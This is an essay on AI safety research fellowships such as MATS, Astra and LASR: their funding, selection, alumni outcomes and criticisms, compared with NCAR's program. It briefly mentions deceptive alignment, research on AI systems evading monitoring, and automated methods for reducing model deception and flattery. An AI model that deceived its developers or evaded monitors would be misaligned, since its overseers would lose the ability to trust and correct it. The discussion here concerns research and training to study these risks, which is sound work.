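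Most of the money comes from a few funders. Anthropic pays for its own program. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports MATS, Constellation and the London office where LASR's teams work. Asya Bergal (2026) writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that her team at Coefficient Giving gave more than $150 million in 2025 to bring people into work on global catastrophic risks, mostly from AI. An earlier grant to LASR was £230,010, according to Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program*.

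The programs also share mentors and office space. Some Astra mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI take part through their companies' own fellowships, and OpenAI offers its safety fellows desks at Constellation. A decision by one funder or company could therefore affect several programs.

### From application to paper at MATS

For the MATS round that starts on January 19, 2027, applicants described their background, named two referees, wrote two answers of about 200 to 600 words, and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advanced in the empirical track, which is for people who run experiments on models, then took one or two assessments of their programming and their "research taste," the ability to pick questions worth pursuing. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Those who passed this stage applied to particular streams and ranked them. Mentors reviewed the applicants, often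 after an interview or a trial task, and ranked the ones they wanted. MATS matched the two sets of rankings and made offers in November, about two months after applications closed.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 passed the first screen and 804 reached the mentors. The mentors invited 519 to a task or interview, ranked 189 and accepted 126, or about 5.7% of all applicants. Four years earlier, MATS accepted a third of its applicants. Pivotal, a similar fellowship, accepts about 3%.

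That summer MATS had language models grade the applications. For the empirical track it combined the grades like this:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS based half of its grade for technical execution on machine learning engineering, 30% on software engineering and 20% on mathematics. It multiplied the grade for research skills by 1.0 if a person's experience directly matched the streams, 0.85 if it was in a neighboring area, and 0.60 if it was in a distant one.

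Suppose a physicist gets 9 out of 10 for research and 7 for everything else. The overall score would be 8.0 with directly relevant experience but only 6.2 with distant experience, because the 9 for research would then count the same as a 5.4 from someone already in the field. This scoring makes sense if the aim is to find people who can finish a project in twelve weeks, but it puts newcomers from other sciences at a disadvantage, even though they may gain more from the program.

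In earlier rounds, applications were only a rough guide to later performance. MATS (2026) compared those applications with mentors' ratings of their fellows, but had no ratings yet for the summer 2026 fellows. A commercial coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Everything in the application together explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one round, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after.

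These figures understate how useful the application is, because only accepted applicants have ratings. Similarly, height matters a great deal in basketball, but it would explain much less of the difference between professional players. Still, the ranking of the strongest applicants must depend partly on luck, and MATS probably rejects many people who would have done as well as those it accepts.

Fellows work with a mentor and a research manager. According to MATS, research managers check in regularly, help with stalled projects, and give advice on publishing and careers. Fellows present a poster at a closing symposium. In one recent round, they rated the program 9.4 out of 10 on average.

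Ten or twelve weeks is rarely long enough to finish a good paper. For autumn 2026, MATS wrote that over 80% of fellows get an extension of 6 to 12 months, at $7,680 a month. This means most MATS fellows spend 8 to 15 months there, so the program is closer to a one-year fellowship than its advertised length suggests.

Marius Hobbhahn paused a PhD in machine learning to join MATS in early 2023. While there, he concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, and that nobody was building tests for it. He found his first colleagues at MATS and used his time there to start Apollo Research, which now does this kind of testing. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS."

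### Where alumni work

The programs report that at least three quarters of their alumni work in AI safety, but they base this on quite different evidence. utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues (2024) surveyed people from MATS's first four rounds for *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers nine fellowships and uses people's career profiles instead of a survey.

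| Program | Share working in AI safety | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 (utilistrutil and colleagues) | 78% | 72 who replied, or 46% of alumni up to summer 2023 |
| MATS, late 2026 (MATS) | 75% | Alumni from before 2026 |
| Astra (Constellation) | Over 80% | First cohort |
| LASR Labs (LASR Labs) | 90% | Previous cohorts |
| Nine fellowships (Clay) | About 80% | 647 alumni and current fellows |

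The 2024 survey reached people between about six months and two years after they left. The true share in AI safety would have been 36% if none of the people who didn't reply were in the field, and 90% if all of them were. The 78% included 29% who were doing alignment research independently. Some no doubt had grants and were doing good work, but others may have been filling time between jobs. Only 49% were working or interning on alignment or control.

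Clay's figure is useful because he does not run any of the programs. But he had no formal definition of working in AI safety and used his own judgment to classify each person, with help from AI tools. He calls the results directional. He also found about 30 people, or 4.5%, who worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows have joined the company full time to work on safety, and that it has helped others find safety jobs elsewhere. If there have been about 200 past fellows, Anthropic has hired around 70 of them. The four-month program is partly a way for the company to assess potential employees, which also helps explain the pay. Astra's alumni have gone to a wider range of employers, including Redwood Research, METR, the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the large AI companies.

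Publications are easier to verify than careers. MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and heard from 123, of whom it could match 106 to application records. About 77% of those from earlier rounds had published something since MATS, compared with 36% of those from the latest round, who had hardly had time to finish anything. Alumni chose whether to answer, and MATS regards the results as an upper bound.

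Anthropic's numbers have the same problem. Early in 2026, Anthropic wrote that over 80% of its first cohort had produced papers and over 40% had joined the company. The figures for all cohorts are now 65% and 35%. The program may have become less selective as it grew, or the later fellows may just need another year.

MATS reports more than 215 publications over four years, with an h-index of 59 (59 of them have at least 59 citations each). LASR Labs says half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort were accepted to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. That is a very good rate for twelve weeks of research.

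MATS reports that about 10% of its first 446 fellows, or roughly 45 people, have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex. The founders of the AI Futures Project began working together through the Astra fellowship, on a scenario they later published as *AI 2027*.

### What would they have done otherwise?

Hobbhahn is sure that Apollo needed MATS, but he had been preparing for AI safety work since 2015 and already had a grant to do it. He would very likely have entered the field anyway. MATS may have changed what work he did in it, which could be worth more than adding another researcher.

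Other alumni say fellowships sped them up. Julian Hazell, who later funded AI governance work, told Bergal that he would probably have entered the field eventually, but that a grant and a governance fellowship made him useful much faster. If a fellowship brings someone into the field a year early, the field gains a year of work rather than a whole career.

In 2023, Bergal's team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four things that had most affected their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. A project the team funded appeared in 60% of the answers. University groups came up most often, at 25%, and only six people (2%) named MATS.

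The low figure for MATS is less damaging than it looks because the answers mainly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small. People also tend to hear about AI safety from a student group or a website before they apply to a fellowship, so they may credit whichever came first. The 60% figure is also questionable, because respondents knew who was asking and the team had found some of them through the organizations it was evaluating.

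In its 2025 survey, MATS also asked how the program had helped. The most common answer was increased skill (32 people), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, but that is true only if the last three answers are added together. A stronger résumé or a reference helps a participant get a job, but the field gains little if someone equally good would otherwise have taken it.

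80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, estimates that BlueDot Impact's AI safety courses have led to the equivalent of nearly 100 careers in the field. Nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's roughly 7,000 students now work in AI safety full time, and the estimate assumes that the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to do so. If the figure were 2%, the estimate would be about 20 careers.

Rejected applicants would provide a better comparison, as they did for the cancer prevention fellowship. MATS could use the 63 people whom mentors ranked in summer 2026 but who ended up on the waiting list. Some of them will reapply and get in, so the comparison needs to begin soon.

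### More fellows than jobs?

Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. He listed every organization he knew of, looked at its staff page, LinkedIn and publications, and made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of people.

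The estimate for technical researchers is probably too low. Readers were surprised that he counted only 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, and one pointed out that his figures for past years kept rising as he found people he had missed. If that pattern continued, the true number of technical researchers would be 50% to 100% higher, or between 900 and 1,200. The field is still small. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

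The fellowships are very large in comparison. One round of MATS is about a fifth the size of the 600. 80,000 Hours reports that Constellation and Kairos, which runs a remote mentorship program called SPAR, estimate that around 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that 80% of fellows stay in the field. If 80% of 2,000 people found work in technical AI safety, the field would gain 1,600 researchers in a year. In McAleese's model, it grows by 21% a year, or about 130 people. That rate is probably too low, because he assumed each organization had been its current size since it was founded. But even if the field had 1,200 people and grew by half in a year, it would add only 600.

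Part of the explanation is that many of the 2,000 are not in programs like MATS. SPAR, for example, took about 300 people in one batch, is remote, accepts part-timers and pays no stipend. Many of its participants are probably not looking for a job yet. The alumni figures also include PhD students and independent researchers, whom a count of organizations can easily miss.

Some people do more than one fellowship. Clay found that 21.5% of the people he looked at had done at least one other fellowship, and 11% had done one afterward. At ERA, another program, 20% of fellows went on to a further fellowship. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists someone with a PhD in alignment who had already done LASR and MATS. A second fellowship can be a sensible way to change subject or supervisor, but it could also mean that a qualified person has not found a permanent job.

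In 2023, MATS responded to the worry about jobs by arguing that its alumni were starting teams that would hire others, and that growing interest in AI would bring in more employers and funders. This was broadly right, as McAleese estimates that the whole field nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2025. The number of fellows may since have grown faster than the number of jobs.

Employers nevertheless complain that they can't find the right people. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found that organizations had few experienced researchers to supervise newcomers, so they wanted recruits who could already work independently. A fellowship of a few months can produce a promising junior researcher, but it can't replace years of experience.

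### Other criticisms and the organizers' replies

Critics also say the programs train the wrong mix of people. *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, an August 2025 essay, says that even jobs outside research tend to go to former researchers. Constellation and Kairos expect only about 300 people in other kinds of fellowship in 2026, compared with the 2,000 expected in research fellowships. One policy institute received thousands of applications for a fellowship, but when it advertised for someone to help run the fellowship, only a few qualified people applied.

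Organizers have largely accepted this. MATS had five tracks in summer 2026 and now has seven, including one for founding organizations and building the field. Constellation has added a strategy and governance stream for people who might start new projects. It is too early to know whether these fellows will take the jobs that are hardest to fill or become researchers like other fellows.

A more serious charge is that the programs help make AI more powerful. People who learn to train and test models at a safety fellowship can use the same skills in capabilities research, which aims to improve what models can do. Only 1.4% of respondents to the 2024 survey had such jobs, but MATS later corrected its account of these cases. Two of the three alumni it then listed worked on pretraining at Anthropic. Ryan Kidd, MATS's director, has since said that eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities,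 which would mean that about 11% of the two groups combined work in capabilities.

Supporters reply that capabilities research is so much larger that extra people make less difference there. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, adding 100 to each increases the capabilities workforce by 1% and the safety workforce by 10%. This is a good argument if the balance between the two matters most, but it is weaker if the main danger is that AI is advancing too fast, because the extra 100 capabilities researchers still speed it up. Anthropic's next round offers fellowships in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems as well as in safety, which makes it harder to separate safety fellowships from capabilities ones.

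Some critics argue that earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bergal answers that anyone who blames these efforts for the companies must also credit them for the movement to prevent catastrophes. That is fair, but the size of each effect is still a matter of personal judgment, and she judges that the benefits have been much larger.

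People also disagree about whom MATS selects. One complaint is that mentors increasingly want skilled machine learning engineers, whether or not those engineers have thought hard about the dangers of AI. In *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, Kidd agreed that many mentors care mainly about research ability, and called this "a feature, not a bug." In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he added that the field can recruit widely without lowering its quality if later programs and funders keep high standards.

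Kidd's position works well when a mentor has chosen a good problem and needs someone to solve it, but less well afterward, when former fellows have to choose problems themselves. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds, so they do not show that fellows got better, although mentors may have come to expect more.

Applying also takes a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded 22 hours on one unsuccessful application to MATS, 13 of them on questions for particular streams. In summer 2026, MATS began reviewing applications centrally and turned down 1,187 people after its first screen but before the mentors' review. If each would otherwise have spent 13 hours on stream applications, the change saved over 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. Pivotal has shortened its main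 form so that most people can finish it in under an hour.

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) asks programs to write rejection letters that tell promising people where to go next. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it often accepts candidates who have applied many times. A letter that told applicants how close they came to being accepted would help them decide whether to reapply.

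A newer objection is that AI may overtake the people these programs train. A reader of Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half of those who start working on AI safety in the next year will always be worse at research than the best AI systems. Bergal replied that newcomers often do useful work within a year, some while still at university. Another reader thought that most of the value comes from explaining the risks and influencing decisions, which depends less on outperforming AI at research. If so, the 300 fellows outside research may matter more than their number suggests.

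## Which features of the NCAR programs would suit AI safety?

NCAR began in 1964 with three fellowships, in a field that was short of researchers. AI safety already trains many fellows for its size, so it has more to learn from the design of NCAR's programs than from their size.

The AI safety organization MATS has already moved toward longer posts. In August 2026 it announced a Residency for experienced researchers to spend 6 to 24 months on their own agendas. The Residency is probably the closest thing AI safety has to ASP, although it pays roughly two to three times as much. MATS planned to make the first offers in late December 2026, so there are no results yet.

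| Feature | At NCAR | In AI safety | Worth copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | One year at first, now up to two | Usually 3 to 5 months, sometimes with an extension | Yes, for people who have already done good research |
| Career stage | Recent PhDs, with separate visits for students and professors | Mostly people early in their careers | Yes, but without requiring a PhD |
| Choice of project | Fellows propose their own | Mentors usually suggest projects | Yes, after a first supervised project |
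| Shared site | Boulder | Mainly Berkeley and London, with some remote work | Partly |
| Exchange with universities | Visits in both directions | Few posts for professors on leave | Yes, and with companies too |
| Independence of the host | A consortium of universities manages NCAR | AI companies, or nonprofits with few funders | Yes, if the host can get access to the best models |
| Jobs afterward | University departments were expanding | Companies and young nonprofits do much of the hiring | No program can copy this |

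The judgments in the last column are inferences from the history of both fields. Nobody has tested them by giving similar people different kinds of fellowship.

### Length of stay and career stage

NCAR's move from one-year to two-year posts shows that its managers came to prefer the longer term, but nobody has compared the careers of one-year and two-year fellows. The best argument for a second year is that it helps people who are changing subjects, as many newcomers to AI safety are.

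AI safety experiments are often quick, however. Iliad, which runs programs on the mathematics of alignment, says in *Announcing* that three months is enough time for fellows to do substantial research. But some employers told MATS in interviews that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Yet some organizations wanted trials of just four weeks, so that they could assess four or five times as many people. A month may show whether somebody fits into a particular team, but not whether they could run a project alone.

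The best reason not to copy NCAR's two-year posts is that AI safety may not have much time. Iliad (2026) argued that "timelines are short," meaning that very powerful AI may arrive soon, and that the field should bring people in as quickly as possible. Iliad added three groups of fellows in 2026, including one for 11 weeks. Short timelines are a stronger reason to start fellowships soon than to keep them short, because a two-year fellow can do useful research from the first few months. But a program with a fixed number of desks can admit fewer people if each stays longer.

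Short fellowships also put off experienced people. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* points out that someone established would have to leave a job and take a large pay cut, with no guarantee of work three months later. MATS has designed part of its Residency for people with research experience in other fields. According to MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*, established academics can take a supported sabbatical of up to two years to redirect their research.

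NCAR's separate programs for students, recent PhDs and professors support this division by career stage. NCAR's PhD requirement would suit AI safety poorly, since many capable people in the field are engineers without a PhD. MATS says many of its strongest candidates did their best work in confidential or unpublished projects, or outside traditional research jobs. Judging such candidates takes more effort than checking for a degree.

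### Ten long places or eighty short ones

ASP usually takes in about ten people for 24 months each, or 240 fellow-months in total. A program could use the same number of fellow-months to host eighty people for three months each. Either plan would keep ten desks full for two years.

Suppose every fellow needs a month to learn the tools and settle on a project, and mentors spend two hours a week with each fellow for the first three months and one hour a week after that. The hours are invented, but a decline is realistic because MATS reported, in an account of its 2024 extension, that mentors usually gave less frequent support after the main program.

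| | Ten two-year places | Eighty three-month places |
|---|---|---|
| Months of research after the first month | 230 | 160 |
| Mentor hours per fellow | 117 | 26 |
| Mentor hours in total | 1,170 | 2,080 |
| Share of the program spent on one poor choice | 10% | 1.25% |

The long places provide more research than the short ones and use a little over half as much mentor time. If newcomers need two months to get started, the gap widens, with 220 months of research from the long places and 80 from the short ones. Each fellow in a long place also gets more than four times as much mentor time. But a program that chooses the wrong person for a long place can waste two years on them.

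The eighty short places would add more researchers to AI safety than the ten long ones. If one in ten short fellows goes into AI safety who would otherwise have done something else, the short program adds eight researchers. The long program could match that only if eight of its ten fellows would otherwise have stayed out of the field. If the short program changes the careers of more than one fellow in eight, it adds more than ten researchers, which is more than the long program has places for.

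The two-year fellows might still contribute more. If half of them would otherwise have stayed out of AI safety, the long program adds five researchers, and each would have to contribute 1.6 times as much as each of the eight from the short program. That is plausible if a two-year post produces people who can lead a team, since employers say they lack senior researchers to supervise juniors. But a program that selects people with strong records will also select many who would have entered AI safety anyway. Neither NCAR nor MATS has measured these effects.

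Programs with the same number of fellow-months can also differ in cost. Eighty MATS stipends of $19,200 would come to about $1.5 million, plus housing and meals. Ten two-year residents would earn a total of between $3.1 million and $5.7 million at the salaries in MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. Much of the difference reflects the residents' seniority.

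MATS's main fellowship already falls between the two plans. If 80% of its fellows stay on for an average of nine more months, 240 fellow-months will cover about 24 people. A program could make the later stage longer and more selective. For example, it could take 24 people for three months, using 72 fellow-months, and then keep the best eight for another 21 months, using the remaining 168. It would have only two fewer long-term fellows than the ASP plan, and it would choose those eight after seeing all 24 work. On the same assumptions, mentors would spend about 1,350 hours.

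This mixed plan looks better than either extreme for people early in their careers. It would not suit professors or senior engineers who cannot leave a job for a three-month trial. They need the longer commitment at the start, and a program can judge them by their past work.

Whether to offer a few long places or many short ones therefore depends mostly on what the field lacks. If too few people know the subject, short places are better. If the field has plenty of promising juniors but too few people to lead them, as MATS's interviews suggest, the next places should be longer. Long places also look better the more time newcomers need to get started.

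### Freedom to choose a project

ASP combines freedom with regular checks. In its 2022 handbook, NCAR encouraged fellows to consider all their opportunities before committing to a project. The fellows met every two weeks to discuss their research, and each presented twice a year. After the first year, NCAR reviewed their progress and asked them for a second-year plan.

MATS is planning something similar. Its residents will have a review about every 12 weeks, and those on the track for independent researchers will also check in with peers every two weeks. Residents will keep control of their research, and MATS calls advisors "a resource, not a line of oversight." Residents founding new agendas must submit a 90-day plan that says what would make them stop or change direction.

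Founders of new agendas also need a plan for publishing their results and preventing misuse. ASP fellows seldom face this problem, because the main risk of a project on clouds is that it fails and wastes the fellow's time. A successful project on how AI systems evade monitoring could help someone build a system that evades it. This is a good reason to give AI safety fellows somewhat less freedom than NCAR gives its fellows, at least over what they publish.

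The strongest objection to letting fellows choose their own projects, though, is that beginners may choose badly. The employers MATS interviewed considered research taste perhaps the most essential skill and one of the hardest to teach. They mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on established agendas. A fellow who spends six months on a bad idea of their own may be less employable than one who completes a good project suggested by a mentor in three.

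People who only carry out other people's ideas get little practice at choosing their own. Most of the technical organizations MATS interviewed expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years. A supervised project followed by a self-chosen one would give fellows practice at both carrying out ideas and choosing them.

AI safety fellowships should leave less time between application and arrival than NCAR does. ASP applicants propose a project about a year before they arrive. AI changes so quickly that a year-old proposal could concern a model nobody uses anymore or a question somebody has already answered. MATS closed applications for its Residency on October 31, 2026, for a start in early 2027. Even with a gap that short, programs should expect fellows to revise their plans when they arrive.

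### Working at one site

NCAR's shared site was actually four sites in or near Boulder in 2022. Fellows sat with the scientists in their field rather than with each other, and met the other fellows at research reviews and lectures. This arrangement is sensible because fellows need daily contact with people who know their subject, but can meet each other every couple of weeks.

The strongest reason for a single site at NCAR was equipment, but AI safety fellows can use computers from almost anywhere. MATS has allowed a lot of remote work. Of the 36 people it accepted for an extension in its spring 2024 program, about 45% worked remotely, 45% at an office in London and 11% in Berkeley. The Residency requires people to be in person for only a third of their stay, at any of three offices.

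MATS has not shown whether fellows do better in an office. Requiring everyone to move to one city would exclude some good people, and the employers are not all in one city. Berkeley is close to several AI companies, while Washington, DC is better for people who want to work on government policy. A program could copy NCAR's practice of seating each fellow near the people most likely to help, without copying its single location.

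An AI safety fellowship would need to provide computing more generously than ASP does. According to NCAR's 2022 handbook, the program's own supercomputer allocation was modest and mainly for testing, so fellows with large simulations had to get time through their host laboratory. This gives the laboratory some control over ambitious projects. MATS provides residents with computing according to need, with no fixed limit, which protects their independence better but could become expensive.

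### Exchange with universities and companies

NCAR's exchange with universities continued beyond the affiliate professorships of 1965. ESWN's *NCAR Advanced Study Program, Faculty Fellowship* describes funding for NCAR scientists to spend time at universities and for professors to visit NCAR.

AI safety could adopt the same arrangement between universities and AI companies. A professor might spend a few months studying a company's models and then teach the findings to students. A company researcher might spend a semester supervising PhD students, who are short of experienced advisors in this field. OpenAI (2026) offers visits in one direction through a pilot fellowship for external researchers, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

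Secrecy is the strongest reason to doubt that this would work as well as it did at NCAR. A visitor there could take home a weather model or a data set, but a visitor to an AI company may see things they can't discuss. The company may also offer them a job at several times a university salary. NCAR's principle that a visit should neither benefit nor penalize the visitor would be hard to apply. A shorter visit paid for by the university or an independent funder, with publication rules agreed beforehand, would reduce both problems.

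### Who should run the program?

Universities managed NCAR through UCAR and could criticize its research. According to Hallgren, UCAR's members adopted a review procedure in 1965. Each year a committee of scientists would choose a third of NCAR's research programs for close review, and NSF would send those programs' proposals to anonymous reviewers. When UCAR reorganized in 1967, it gave all its member universities equal standing.

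Companies do the leading work on AI, and they also train some of the people who study its safety. Anthropic assigns fellows to some of its highest-priority questions. These may be excellent questions, but a fellow at any AI company has less reason to ask whether the company should release its next model, or whether its safety plans are good enough. Fellows may also hesitate to criticize a company they hope will hire them.

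The best argument against copying UCAR's structure is that an independent host would have trouble getting access to the most capable models. A company can let its fellows study a system before releasing it and provide engineers who know how it works. Independence is most useful for studying companies' decisions and testing their claims, and less important for technical experiments that anyone can repeat on an open model.

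NCAR's independence had limits too. NCAR depended heavily on NSF, and it now asks fellows to relate their work to a theme in its strategic plan. A consortium of universities can protect researchers from one employer's interests but still leave them subject to a sponsor's.

### Proposals for a shared institute

In March 1958, UCAR's founders argued about whether their new center should be a laboratory with shared facilities or a "think tank" like the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and whether it could be both. Proposals for AI safety differ in similar ways.

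The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes a small think tank with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of about $12 million a year, or roughly $860,000 per scholar including staff and activities. It is modeled partly on the RAND Corporation, where researchers spent about fifteen years developing ideas such as deterrence and crisis stability for nuclear strategy. The proposed think tank would give scholars time to develop similar ideas for AI, but governments may have to make important decisions about AI in far less than fifteen years.

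Others want an institution more like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Baldi, a computer scientist, proposes hundreds of permanent staff working with thousands of academic laboratories. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* suggests facilities under government oversight, where companies would have to collaborate on safety and outside researchers could study the internals of large models. These facilities would address the access problem an independent fellowship faces, but they would require much more money and political power than NCAR's founders had.

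A membership organization might be easier to start. *An International Collaborative Hub for Advancing AI Safety* proposes one in which AI companies, universities and nonprofits would share safety research. Members that contributed more would get access to more sensitive material, so the leading companies would usually have the most access. UCAR's equal membership worked partly because its members were all universities, and companies are unlikely to share valuable secrets on equal terms.

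Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* favors an international body but examines the unusual historical conditions behind CERN before using it as a model. NCAR calls for the same caution because its founders had a government agency willing to pay for shared equipment and a subject in which everyone benefits from better data, while AI companies are competitors.

A new institute could also make the shortage of supervisors worse. When two of NCAR's planners raised the same worry in 1958, Horace Byers of the University of Chicago cut the proposed staff from 300 to 200 and replied that many of the staff would be engineers and technicians. An AI safety institute would need experienced researchers from the start, most of whom already supervise someone. The MATS Residency may be a better first step, since it can take up to 30 people a year without a new institution. It would be worth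 seeing how many senior people apply before creating permanent posts for them.

### Jobs afterward

ASP started when universities were adding programs in atmospheric science. UCAR's founding members had been almost the only American universities with PhD programs in the field. By 1962, 20 to 25 institutions were interested in it, and by April 1966 UCAR had 23 members. Departments needed professors, and each professor could train several more researchers. ASP benefited from this growth but can't have caused much of it, because it had made only eight appointments by then.

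An AI safety fellow is more likely to go to a company or a small nonprofit. These employers can create jobs quickly, but they can take only as many junior people as they can supervise. Some large organizations in MATS's interviews had work for more people but could not get permission to hire them. A researcher at a company may directly influence a very capable model, which few professors can do. But professors who supervise PhD students train researchers for other organizations as well as their own.

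The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers from 59 people before a meeting on existential risk in February 2026. One respondent said that most fellowships act as internship programs for the AI companies, which was fine but not enough. People at the meeting broadly agreed that the field was short of talent, not money, though critics pointed out that the organizers had invited a fairly narrow part of the field.

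A fellowship focused on research, like ASP, would not fix every staffing shortage in AI safety, because two years of independent research would be an inefficient way to train someone for a job such as chief of staff. Constellation and Kairos started a residency in 2026 for program managers, founders and other generalists, after talking with about 30 leaders of organizations.

Programs can't make the job market grow, but they can make hiring easier. The employers MATS interviewed wanted mentors to rate fellows' independence, speed and research taste on a common scale. This would take little effort and would help fellows who did good work with a mentor the employer doesn't know. The MATS Residency will also give people four to eight weeks of support after they finish.

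### When AI does part of the research

AI safety researchers can be much less confident than atmospheric scientists could be in the 1960s that their skills will remain useful for decades. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI companies increasingly use AI systems in their research. Lermen (2026) collects forecasts by people at those companies, including two about automating research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted a fully automated research system by 2028, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI research and development would need no human involvement by the end of 2028.

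A fellow who starts a two-year post in early 2027 would finish just after that date. If these forecasts are right, much of what the fellow learned in the first year could be out of date by then. Respondents to the February survey expected a broader change to take longer. Their median date for an even chance of AI that could do over 90% of jobs was 2033, although 22% of them put it at 2030 or earlier. If the median date is right, a fellow who finishes in early 2029 would have about four years to use the training before such AI arrives.

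AI can already do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), AI systems proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced the failures they targeted while mostly preserving the models' other abilities. This research came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, so fellows there have helped automate some of the work that fellows do.

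The study used failures that public tests can already measure, so an AI system can try many methods and keep those with the best scores. Research on a danger that nobody knows how to measure is harder to automate, because somebody first has to decide what a good result would look like. People at the February meeting still disagreed about whether automated alignment research was a real strategy or merely a hope.

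Automation will probably make training in routine experiments less valuable and training in judgment more valuable. Employers told MATS they expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They also said senior engineers got more out of AI tools because they noticed badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it. But people usually acquire that judgment by doing junior work. If employers stop offering junior jobs, longer fellowships could be one of the few places left to learn that judgment.

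AI tools could also make short fellowships more productive. If they cut the starting period in the earlier example from a month to two weeks, the eighty short places would provide 200 months of research and the ten long ones 235. The long places would lose much of their advantage, and the case for two-year posts would then depend mainly on whether people learned to choose problems and check results in the extra time.

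Long posts should therefore fund a person without tying them to a project, as ASP does. The freedom to change projects would be even more useful in AI safety, because a new AI model could become able to do a fellow's project before the fellow has finished it.
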